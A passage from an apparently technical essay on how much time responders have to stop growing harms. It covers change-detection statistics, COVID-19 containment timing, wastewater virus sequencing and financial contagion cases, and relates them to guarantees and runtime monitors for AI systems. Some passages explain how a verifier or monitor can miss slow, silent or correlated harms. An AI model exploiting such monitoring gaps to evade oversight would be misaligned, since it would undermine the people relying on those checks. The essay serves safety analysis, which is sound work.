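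The allowance is uncertain too. If the doubling time is two days rather than three, the allowance drops from 20 days to 13, and the original agency is late 39% of the time. Chance alone can also shorten the allowance, because an outbreak that happens to spread quickly at first stays ahead. Four hours after release, the simulated Code-Red worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but 80% in the run at the 95th percentile. Moore and colleagues called designing for the average case "inadvisable" because such a system would fail regularly. A late response is even more likely if a fast outbreak also overloads the laboratory, because the allowance then shrinks as the response slows.

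### Detection delay and false alarms

An agency can detect a harm sooner by reacting to weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Statisticians study this trade-off under the name "sequential change detection."

Suppose that foresters report about 100 dead trees on an ordinary day, with chance variation of about 10 either way, and that a new infection adds a little over three a day. That increase is too small to detect from any single day's count. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, procedure, which combines evidence from many days. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes it in a survey of the field. Each day receives a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely that day's count is with the infection than without it. The scores average below zero on ordinary days and above zero once the infection has begun.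 The agency keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises the alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to it. A false alarm requires a run of chance fluctuations, and each unit added to the threshold makes such a run less likely by a roughly constant factor. A real change pushes the total up at a steady rate, so each added unit lengthens the delay by about the same amount.

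In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, no procedure can do better than this:

smallest worst-case delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the average daily score after the change, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In the tree example it is about 0.05 nats a day. If the agency accepts one false alarm in ten years, or about 3,650 days, the natural logarithm of 3,650 is 8.2, and dividing that by 0.05 gives a delay of about 164 days.

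That figure is a first approximation, and it is too high for weak signals. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) computed the delays numerically in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. With 0.005 nats per observation and one false alarm in every 5,000 observations, the CUSUM procedure takes 483 observations to detect a change, while Lorden's rule gives about 1,700. For the tree example, a closer calculation gives about 85 days, during which the infection spreads undetected.

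The agency can reduce the delay in two ways. The first is to accept a false alarm every year instead of every ten years, which saves about six weeks. This may be worthwhile if a laboratory can dismiss a false alarm in a day or two, so quick confirmation helps to shorten the noticing stage. The second is to gather better information. If inspectors could exclude half of the ordinary tree deaths, for instance by recognising trees that drought had killed, the information per day would double and the delay would fall to about 50 days with no additional false alarms.

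Lorden's rule applies to a signal of constant strength, such as a steady three extra deaths a day, but a spreading infection gives a stronger signal every day. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) analyzes this case and applies its method to new waves of a pandemic. When the signal grows exponentially, the detection delay depends mainly on the growth rate, and rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If a harm doubles every three days, going from one false alarm every ten years to one every hundred years adds about half a day to the delay. For the constant signal in the tree example, the same change adds 46 days under Lorden's rule.

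In practice, an alarm for a growing harm has to wait until the harm stands out from the ordinary fluctuations in the data, so its detection size depends much more on how noisy the data are than on how strict the agency is about false alarms. Harms whose evidence fades are much harder to detect. Liang and colleagues note that detection becomes extremely poor if the information in each observation shrinks in proportion to the number of observations since the change, so that the hundredth carries only about a hundredth as much as the first. Something like this could happen if foresters got used to dead trees and gradually stopped reporting them.

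These calculations also assume that the agency knows roughly what the harm will look like. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) notes that in applications such as detecting a pandemic, the decision maker generally doesn't know how the change will unfold and may have to design the test conservatively. Lorden had already shown how to test for many possible sizes of change at once, with about the same delay as if the size were known, when false alarms are rare. But someone still has to choose which data to watch, and there may be no suitable data for a harm that nobody anticipated.

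Some statisticians consider Lorden's measure too pessimistic because it assumes that the change begins after the least helpful possible run of earlier data. In *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), Moustakides argues that the milder alternatives also make an assumption, that the timing of the change does not depend on what observers have already seen. This is doubtful for a harm that has passed a verifier. If the verifier and the agency use the same reports, a plan is more likely to pass when those reports look normal, which is also when the agency has least reason to be suspicious. Planning for Lorden's worst case therefore seems safer.

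### Where the exponential model breaks down

Some harms reach their full size immediately. If an AI system sends a wrong dosage setting to every infusion pump in a hospital network in one update, the time available to respond is zero, however good the monitoring is. The operators can create time to respond by updating 1% of the pumps first and waiting before they update the rest. The wait has to be longer than it takes to notice a wrong dose and cancel the rollout.

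Growth also slows as fewer potential victims remain, which makes the formula too strict for a harm like Code-Red. Going from 1% to 90% of the vulnerable machines would take an hour and a half at a constant doubling rate, but takes about two and a quarter hours when some attempts hit machines already infected. This error is on the safe side, and it is small when the tolerable size is a small fraction of the population. The slowdown can cause a more serious error when someone uses past cases to judge how well a response works, because an outbreak that stopped after killing most of the susceptible trees looks, in the records, much like one that the agency stopped.

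The damage from a slow harm may continue after the harm stops growing. The 13-year allowance for a harm that doubles every two years is only the time left to stop its growth. If the damage is permanent, the tolerable size has to be one that people would accept permanently. Recovery may also become impossible beyond some smaller size, which should then replace the tolerable size in the formula. Suppose a disease has killed 100 trees of a rare species when foresters recognise it. The specification sets the tolerable size at 10,000 deaths, but the species cannot recover from the loss of more than 1,000. The allowance is then 6.6 years instead of 13. Even that assumes the agency will be as capable in six years as it is today, and a slow harm may weaken the institutions that are supposed to stop it.

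## Applying the calculation to pandemics

COVID-19 is a good test of the time-allowance formula, because researchers have since estimated both how fast the virus spread and how many people had caught it when the authorities first took notice. The formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left before the harm becomes intolerable. It gives less than three days to try to contain COVID-19 in Wuhan, but the authorities took 23 days to close the city. Other diseases leave much more time, or are much easier to stop, depending largely on whether people feel ill before they become infectious.

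### The first weeks of COVID-19

Nobody recorded the first infection. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* combines the virus's family tree with simulated epidemics and dates it to around 4 November 2019. *Dating first cases of COVID-19* (Roberts, Rossman and Jarić, 2021) uses another method and gives 17 November, with a margin of error reaching back to 4 October. The virus spread very little at first. In the simulations behind *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, the typical epidemic had no hospitalizations by 1 December, so even a perfect hospital alarm would probably have had nothing to detect until then.

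On 31 December, Chinese authorities told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. About 3,400 people, including those never tested, had probably caught the virus by the time the authorities recognised the outbreak, but China had reported only 44 cases by 3 January. Researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January, and the authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

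*Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues, 2020) collected 11 early studies of the doubling time, with estimates from 2.3 to 7.4 days. The dates above help to narrow that range. Growing from one infection to 3,400 takes 11.7 doublings, or one every 4.9 days if the outbreak began on 4 November and one every 3.8 days if it began on 17 November. The last two rows of the table extrapolate from the 3,400 infections using a doubling time of five days, which is reasonable, if slightly generous to the responders.

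| Date | Event | Estimated infections so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 4 November 2019 | First infection | 1 |
| 31 December 2019 | Authorities report the cluster | 3,400 |
| 11 January 2020 | Researchers publish the genome | 16,000 |
| 23 January 2020 | Authorities close Wuhan | 80,000 |

With a doubling time of 7.4 days, the last figure would be about 29,000. With 2.3 days, it would be 3.5 million, which is hard to believe for a city of about 11 million people. The fastest estimated growth rates therefore cannot have held for the whole period.

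The time allowance also depends on the tolerable size, and epidemiologists don't agree on what counts as controlling an outbreak. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), give three possible definitions: eliminating the disease from an area, stopping its growth, or keeping the number of severe cases manageable. For elimination, one possible limit comes from Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*. They simulated outbreaks of a similar virus and assumed that one which reached 5,000 cases was too large to end within 12 to 16 weeks. With that as the tolerable size:

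time allowance = 5 days × log2(5,000 / 3,400) = 2.8 days

The allowance runs from 1.3 to 4.1 days across the range of doubling times. The response took at least 23 days, so ordinary containment, which relies on finding and isolating patients, had failed in Wuhan almost as soon as anyone could have tried it.

If the tolerable size had been 100,000 infections, the allowance would have been 24 days, and closing the city on day 23 would have been just in time. The closure did stop the growth there. The average number of people each patient infected fell to between 0.4 and 1.0 shortly afterwards, according to the peer-reviewed estimates that Biggerstaff and colleagues collected. But travellers had already carried the virus elsewhere, and by 7 March there were 101,927 known cases in 94 countries.

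### What an earlier alarm would have gained

The Wuhan outbreak was reported to the WHO 57 days after the probable first infection. Simulations suggest that continuous testing for unfamiliar viruses, which several governments have considered funding, would have gained little time. Routine testing of hospital patients with severe symptoms would have found the virus after about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400, or about three days earlier. Testing the city's sewage would have found it after about 4,600 infections, later than doctors did. Testing air travellers would have gained nothing, because few people were both ill and flying.

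The three days gained in hospitals would have doubled the time allowance for containment from 2.8 to 5.6 days, still far short of 23. With the same response time, about 55,000 people would have caught the virus by the time the authorities closed the city, instead of 80,000. Because infections doubled every five days, the delay after the alarm did more harm than the late detection. If the authorities had detected the virus on the same date but closed the city ten days sooner, the figure would have been about 20,000.

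The result for sewage testing depends on how many people each treatment plant serves. In Wuhan, each plant served about 650,000 people, enough to dilute the virus from the first few hundred patients. In the simulations, sewage testing would have detected the outbreak before doctors did at plants serving fewer than 480,000 people, and the average plant worldwide serves 25,000. The simulated gains were also much greater for diseases that spread slowly. Hospital testing would have detected HIV about 110 weeks earlier than doctors did, because finding an outbreak a few doublings sooner saves more time when each doubling takes longer.

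### Which outbreaks isolation can stop

A fast response achieves little if the measure used can't stop the disease. The simplest measure is to isolate people when they fall ill. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) used two numbers to work out when this is enough. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. The other, θ (theta), is the proportion of infections that happen before the patient has symptoms, or that come from people who never develop any.

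Isolating patients the moment they show symptoms prevents everything except the infections that θ counts. On average, R0 × θ new infections per patient remain, and the outbreak shrinks if that is less than one. Isolation alone can therefore work only if:

θ < 1/R0

| Disease | R0 | Share of transmission without symptoms (θ) | What isolation alone would require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS (2003) | 2 to 4 | below 11% | θ below 25% to 50% |
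| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | R0 below 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | R0 below 1.25 |

SARS easily meets the condition. Patients carried the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them before then. Influenza might meet it if the strain were not very contagious, but Fraser and colleagues expected influenza to be very difficult to control even with 90% effective isolation and contact tracing (finding and quarantining the people a patient has met). HIV is not especially contagious by this measure, but isolating or counselling people with AIDS would have done little to stop its early spread, because most of them had passed the virus on years before.

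In practice, isolation is imperfect and delayed. If it prevents a fraction ε of the infections that people with symptoms would otherwise cause, the average number of new infections per patient becomes R0 × (1 − ε + εθ). For SARS, with an R0 of 3 and θ at 11%, isolation that is 75% effective brings this number to almost exactly one, so about 75% is the minimum needed to keep the outbreak from growing. A delay has the same effect as a larger θ, because a patient who stays home with a fever for three days before being isolated keeps infecting people during that time.

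*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020) studied 212 early patients, most of them in China. The average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January to about two days by 22 January. By the paper's calculation, a two-day delay would have been short enough to stop the outbreak with an R0 of 2 if less than 27% of transmission came from people with few symptoms. With an R0 of 3, that share would have had to be under 3%, and with an R0 above 3.2, two days would have been too long even if the share were zero. The paper cites an estimate that the true share was between a third and a half. At that level, even immediately isolating everyone with clear symptoms might not have stopped the outbreak.

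Contact tracing can make up some of the difference because it reaches people before they feel ill. Hellewell and colleagues simulated 1,000 outbreaks for each combination of assumptions. In their central scenario, R0 is 2.5, 15% of transmission happens before symptoms, 20 people are infected at the start, and patients typically isolate about three and a half days after falling ill. Tracing 80% of contacts ended 89% of these outbreaks within 12 weeks. That fell to 31% when the typical delay before isolation was eight days, as in the early weeks in Wuhan, and to 37% when the delay stayed short but one infection in ten produced no noticeable symptoms.

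The number of people infected at the start matters just as much, because each initial case begins its own chain of infections and health workers have to end all of them. If they succeed with 20 initial cases 89% of the time, they should succeed with 40 about 79% of the time (0.89²), which fits the finding that the chance of control with 40 initial cases was below 80%. The 3,400 infections in Wuhan on 31 December amount to 170 groups of 20, so by the same rough calculation, the chance of ending every chain within 12 weeks would be less than one in a hundred million. The simulations also assume that health workers can trace any number of contacts, but at 20 contacts per patient, Wuhan would have needed to trace 68,000 people.

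So a disease outbreak sets two time limits, one for the outbreak as a whole and one for each patient. The systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* puts the second at two to three days from a patient's first symptoms. Within that time, health workers must isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the patient's contacts. Hong Kong, which traced contacts among other measures, recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in its first four and a half months.

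Imperfect control measures work much better against a disease that barely spreads between people. In *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations*, Avkan, Gokool and colleagues (2025) simulated H5N1 bird flu passing from poultry to British farm workers and then from person to person. They assumed that 40% of infections caused no symptoms and that health workers traced only 40% of contacts. With an R0 of 1.1, tracing and isolation cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to seven, and the largest in 9,000 runs from 5,705 cases to fewer than 1,000. The benefit shrank when they assumed a higher proportion of infections without symptoms.

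More than three quarters of these simulated outbreaks had no more than ten cases even when nobody intervened, because a chain of infections can die out by chance. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues point out that this is different from bringing an outbreak under control. An estimate of how often human responses fail, if based on past outbreaks, should therefore leave out those that would have ended by themselves. Counting them as successes would make the failure rate look too low.

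### How fast health agencies and vaccine makers respond

The 7-1-7 target allows eight days from detecting an outbreak to completing the early actions, and infections that double every five days triple in that time. To keep the total below 5,000, an agency that took all eight days would have had to detect COVID-19 before about 1,650 people had caught it, assuming the early actions were enough to stop the growth. But a quarter of the early responses that Bochner and colleagues timed took more than 15 days. Infections would grow eightfold in 15 days, so an agency that took that long would have had to detect COVID-19 before about 600 people had caught it.

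Vaccines take much longer. In 2021 the G7 governments backed the vaccine-funding organisation CEPI's goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the British regulator authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after researchers published the virus's genome. That was much faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new kind of virus. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, manufacturers had a familiar design to adapt, but American regulators still didn't approve the first vaccines until 143 days after the WHO declared an emergency. None of these figures includes the months needed to make and give enough doses to slow the spread.

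If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which turns one infection into about a million. A vaccine can therefore save many lives in a fast pandemic, but it cannot contain one unless something else slows the spread until it arrives. To keep the 3,400 infections of 31 December from growing past 100,000 before a vaccine arrived on day 100, other measures would have had to lengthen the doubling time from five days to about three weeks. To keep them below 100,000 until the actual vaccine arrived, the doubling time would have had to be about ten weeks. By comparison, the early models that Biggerstaff and colleagues reviewed suggested that combined restrictions could delay the epidemic's peak by up to a month.

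A prompt warning can be useful even when containment is hopeless. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, along with evidence that it was spreading fast. The United States had its first case a week later, and Omicron was dominant there by the end of December. *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (US National Academies, 2024) describes how the warning gave laboratories time to start testing for the variant and hospitals time to protect their supply of intensive-care beds. The warning counts as a success if the aim was to keep the number of severe cases manageable, but not if it was to keep Omicron out.

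### Looking for unknown viruses in sewage

All these responses begin with somebody noticing sick people. Wastewater metagenomic sequencing can in principle detect an outbreak earlier, because people shed viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill. A laboratory takes a sample from a treatment plant, extracts the genetic material and reads millions or billions of short fragments of it. A PCR test finds only the viruses it was designed to find, but sequencing can read genetic material from any virus in the sample. A computer can then compare the fragments with those of known dangerous viruses, or look for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week. The second approach assumes less about the threat, but it needs a long series of samples and is more likely to raise false alarms, because harmless microbes also become more common at times.

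Viruses are hard to detect in wastewater because they contribute almost none of the genetic material in it. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined sequencing data from earlier wastewater studies with local infection rates. When 1% of the population caught the COVID-19 virus in a given week, the virus accounted for between 0.4 and 240 of every billion fragments sequenced, depending on the study. The differences probably come from the sewers as well as the laboratories, since rainwater dilutes samples and viruses decay on the way to the treatment plant.

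Grimm and colleagues then estimated the yearly cost of a single-site system that would collect 100 fragments of a similar virus by the time a given share of the local population had caught it. Each of the three columns is based on data from a different study.

| Share of the population infected at detection | Most sensitive study | Middle study | Least sensitive study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
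| 1 in 10,000 | $2.0 million | $7.9 million | over $1 billion |

Detection in the second row comes 6.6 doublings earlier than in the first. If infections double every five days, that is 33 days earlier, for an extra $1.8 million a year at a site like the best one. Laboratories can cut the cost by using chemical probes that pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses. With probes for respiratory viruses, detection at 1 in 10,000 would cost $69,100 a year using data from one study and $287,000 using data from another. But probes only work for viruses chosen in advance, and they may make the system less sensitive to an unexpected one.

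A negative result is also hard to interpret. The National Academies warn that finding nothing at a large treatment plant may only mean that the virus is below the test's detection limit. They suggest concentrating on places where a new infection is likely to arrive, such as international airports, and deciding beforehand how to respond to a positive result. For instance, testing the waste from a single aircraft is most useful if officials are prepared to contact its passengers.

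By 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research project on early detection, and its partner laboratories were regularly sequencing wastewater from several US cities. A network of this size can show that the method works in daily use. However, an outbreak that starts in a city without wastewater monitoring may be well advanced by the time it reaches a monitored city.

### Outbreaks that spread without symptoms

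The Observatory's main concern is what it calls a stealth pandemic, in which an infection spreads very widely before anyone notices, for example because people carry it for years before they fall ill, as with HIV. Such an infection would be the purest example of a delayed harm. Clinics would see nothing unusual, so an AI system's runtime monitor that relied on their reports would not detect it.

In Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats*, the Observatory doubts that anyone would detect such an outbreak early enough to suppress it. But it expects major benefits from detecting one even after 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 people have been infected. Uninfected people could start protecting themselves, and work on treatments and vaccines could begin months or years sooner.

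How much this helps depends on how fast the infection spreads. Suppose the aim is to stop it before it reaches 1 person in 10, which is a very high limit for a dangerous disease. The number of people infected doubles 6.6 times as the infection goes from 1 person in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and 3.3 times as it goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

| Doubling time | Allowance if found at 1 in 1,000 | Allowance if found at 1 in 100 |
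| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 33 days | 17 days |
| 30 days | 199 days | 100 days |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive in time only if the doubling time were at least 15 days for detection at 1 in 1,000, or 30 days for detection at 1 in 100. If the vaccine took 326 days, as it did for COVID-19, those minimums would rise to 7 weeks and 14 weeks. In a pandemic spreading as fast as COVID-19, only measures that people can take at once, such as wearing masks and staying at home, would be quick enough.

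Fraser and colleagues estimate the doubling time as roughly 0.69 times the generation time, divided by R0 − 1. The generation time is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If the generation time is two months and R0 is 2.5, the number of infections doubles about every four weeks. Optimism about late detection is therefore reasonable for a disease like HIV, which people pass on over a period of years. It is much less reasonable if people become infectious within days and only the symptoms are slow to appear.

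Sceptics of early detection add that governments may take longer to act on an alarm from sewage than on one from a hospital, because a sewage sample doesn't identify patients or show whether the disease is mild or severe. Suppose a sequencing laboratory spots a new virus on day 10 but needs a week of further tests to convince the government, while hospitals would have noticed unusual patients on day 15. The laboratory's five-day lead would then not speed up the response. This objection is strong for diseases that quickly make people ill but weaker for silent outbreaks, which hospitals would not notice by day 15, and perhaps not even by year five.

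However, the response to a silent outbreak cannot start until the government believes the alarm. Persuasion is a problem because the government would have to impose burdensome measures on a population in which nobody appeared to be ill. Bradshaw acknowledges that governments may find some sources of evidence more credible than others, and suggests that a signal from sewage could trigger more targeted sampling of individuals. This would produce identifiable cases, but it would take more time.

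Late detection could also be useful if an infection had a long incubation period and doctors had a treatment that stopped it from causing disease. They could still help people who caught it years earlier, so the time available would last until those people fell ill. The treatment would have to exist already or researchers would have to develop it within the incubation period, and the first effective combinations of HIV drugs came some 15 years after doctors first described AIDS.

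### What a guarantee could assume

An AI system might schedule deliveries between poultry farms, with a guarantee that covers one week. A delivery could spread bird flu to a farm where a worker catches it weeks later and passes it on. The guarantee might rely on the assumption that the health agency would then keep the outbreak below 1,000 people.

For a visible outbreak, that assumption can be well founded. When Avkan and colleagues simulated tracing and isolation at an R0 of 1.1, none of the 9,000 runs reached 1,000 cases, which suggests a failure rate well below the 1.8% that was tolerable for the nursery AI. But this result holds only for a virus that barely spreads between people, and viruses that have newly reached humans are under strong pressure to spread better. In the central scenario of Hellewell and colleagues, with an R0 of 2.5 and only 20 initial cases, the response failed 11%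 of the time, about six times the tolerable rate. The contract should therefore state the largest R0 and θ for which it holds, and the largest number of people who can be infected when the agency finds the outbreak. Above those values, its writers should assume that the response will fail to contain the outbreak.

The health agency's record of containing visible outbreaks is no evidence that it would contain a silent one. Unless somebody is looking for infections in people who feel well, the probability that society fails to contain a silent outbreak is close to one, and the calculation should use that figure. Sewage monitoring could justify a lower probability, but only if the infection spreads slowly, the laboratory has measured how small an outbreak it can detect in the cities concerned, and the government has agreed in advance to act on the result. Even then, if monitoring detected the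 infection only once 1 in 1,000 people had it, a city the size of Wuhan would already have about 11,000 infections. Detection at that point could save many lives, but it would be far too late to meet a specification that allows 1,000 cases.

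## Applying the calculation to financial contagion

The time allowance is usually days for an epidemic, but it can be minutes in financial markets and less than a second for a single firm. Three American cases show how responses fare at that speed: the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. In all three, people reacted too late to spare the first victim. An automatic pause limited the spread in 2010, and a rescue that officials put together over a weekend limited it in 2023.

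### How losses spread

One firm's loss can become another's through forced selling. Suppose a fund has borrowed $80 million to buy $100 million of shares, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least a fifth of the shares' value. If the shares fall 5%, the fund's own money drops from $20 million to $15 million, which is enough for only $75 million of shares, so the fund has to sell $20 million of its remaining $95 million. Those sales push the price down further, and other funds that hold the same shares may have to sell too.

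As with an infection, the outcome depends on whether each round of losses is smaller than the last. If every dollar of losses causes another 50 cents of losses through forced sales, total losses are twice the original loss. At 90 cents they are ten times the original, and at a dollar or more the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it.

Withdrawals spread differently, because a bank invests most of its deposits and can repay the first people who ask but not everyone at once. If others are withdrawing, a depositor without insurance does best to withdraw too, even if the bank is sound. Economists call this a *strategic complementarity*, meaning an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Firms that have never dealt with each other can also fail together because they own the same assets, and trading programs can trigger each other's trades without any person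 making a decision.

### The five-second pause of 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

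A rule like that can create a feedback loop. Traders who buy contracts only to resell them seconds later add to the volume without adding a lasting buyer. If they raise the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program raises its own sales from 1,800 a minute to 3,600. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that such intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 between them, net of those they had sold.

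By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Selling at its average pace, the program alone would have filled them in about 23 seconds. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. they were nearly back to their level before the fall.

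Nobody needed to understand the crash for the pause to work. During the regulators' preliminary review, the CFTC's chairman said at a hearing that one of the questions on everyone's mind was "What happened on Thursday?" The regulators' joint report came out almost five months after the crash (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

The pause protected only the market where it happened. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45 because they had few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, a kind of correction that isn't available to health agencies.

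It is hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused. The timing is strong evidence that it helped, but researchers still disagree about the crash itself. For example, the data firm Nanex argued that the large seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, while a later study found that half of its orders were of that kind. This was also an easy case for a pause. Nothing had happened to make American companies worth less, so buyers only had to notice that prices were too low.

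### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function.

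Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the old function and reported an error. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Knight had an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened, and the fault then did its damage in half that time.

Knight had also received customer orders to be filled once the market opened. When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending trades for its share of these orders and kept going long after it had filled them. Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, lagged when volume was high and gave no automatic alerts. They also couldn't tell where the position was coming from, because the account collected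 trades from several sources.

The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too. Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the opening. By then, the old function had processed only 212 customer orders, but the firm had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

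This harm grew at a fairly steady rate instead of doubling, so the time allowance is the remaining tolerable loss divided by the loss per minute. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so if it could have tolerated a loss of $100 million, it had a little under ten minutes from the opening. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million position limit in less than a second.

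Only an automatic stop could have enforced such a limit, and Knight had not connected one, although it had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies elsewhere in the firm. A federal rule already required pre-set limits on orders, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

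Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. But Knight bore most of the loss. That isn't evidence of a good response, because the fault was confined to Knight's order system and continued until its staff managed to stop it.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed slowly at first, in ways supervisors could see, and then too quickly for anyone to stop it.

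In 2020 and 2021, technology companies deposited large amounts of money with SVB, which put much of it into long-dated government-backed bonds. These were safe from default but would lose value if interest rates rose. Figures in *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, imply that the bank held about $91 billion of bonds it intended to keep until they matured. Given their average duration of 6.2 years, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have reduced their value by $5–6 billion. Accounting rules let the bank keep recording them at their original cost.

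A short-window guarantee would have missed this harm. A verifier that checked each bond purchase in 2021 for losses over the next week could have approved them all, because the bonds were sound and interest rates did not rise sharply until 2022.

Supervisors did notice the bank's problems, and in November 2021 they issued six findings on how it managed its cash needs. They issued three more on its governance in May 2022, and in August 2022 they lowered its ratings for the first time since at least 2017. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In its review, the Federal Reserve judged its own supervision "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. The response still had not taken effect when the bank failed,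 sixteen months after the November 2021 findings, so detection latency was not the main problem in the slow stage.

Adding staff did not solve this. The supervisory team had grown from about eight people to 20 in March 2021, but the new team needed time to make its own assessment, and it had inherited a satisfactory rating that made a downgrade harder to justify. Most investors did no better. On 1 March 2023, nine days before the bank failed, only one of the 24 stock analysts covering it recommended selling its shares, although short sellers had been increasing their bets against it since April 2022.

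The fast stage took two days. On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday depositors withdrew over $40 billion. By Friday morning the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more that day, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that morning, which stopped withdrawals and ended the run on SVB.

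Earlier runs were much slower. *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives figures for two of them that can be compared with SVB's.

| Bank | Share of deposits with insurance | Share withdrawn | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
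| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 6% | about 85%, including withdrawals expected on the second day | 2 days |

The St. Louis paper attributes the difference more to how connected or similar the depositors were than to smartphones and online banking, which many people blamed. It finds little in the record to suggest that technology made depositors in 1984 and 2008 wait several days. SVB's customers were largely start-ups with the same small circle of investors, so they heard the same advice at the same time. Lack of insurance gave them a reason to leave, but Continental's depositors had nearly as little insurance and took five times as long to withdraw a much smaller share of deposits.

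Other banks were still in danger. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday 12 March. That evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature would have access to all their money on Monday, including uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to other banks against the full face value of their bonds. The rescue limited the spread but did not end it, and First Republic Bank failed seven weeks later.

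Officials had time to arrange the rescue because SVB failed on a Friday and large transfers between American banks did not settle at weekends, which gave them about two days. If SVB had announced its losses on a Monday, they would have had to decide within hours or let the run continue at other banks. Someone writing a guarantee in 2022 also could not have used this rescue as the response assumption, because no agency had promised to protect uninsured deposits.

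### What circuit breakers can catch

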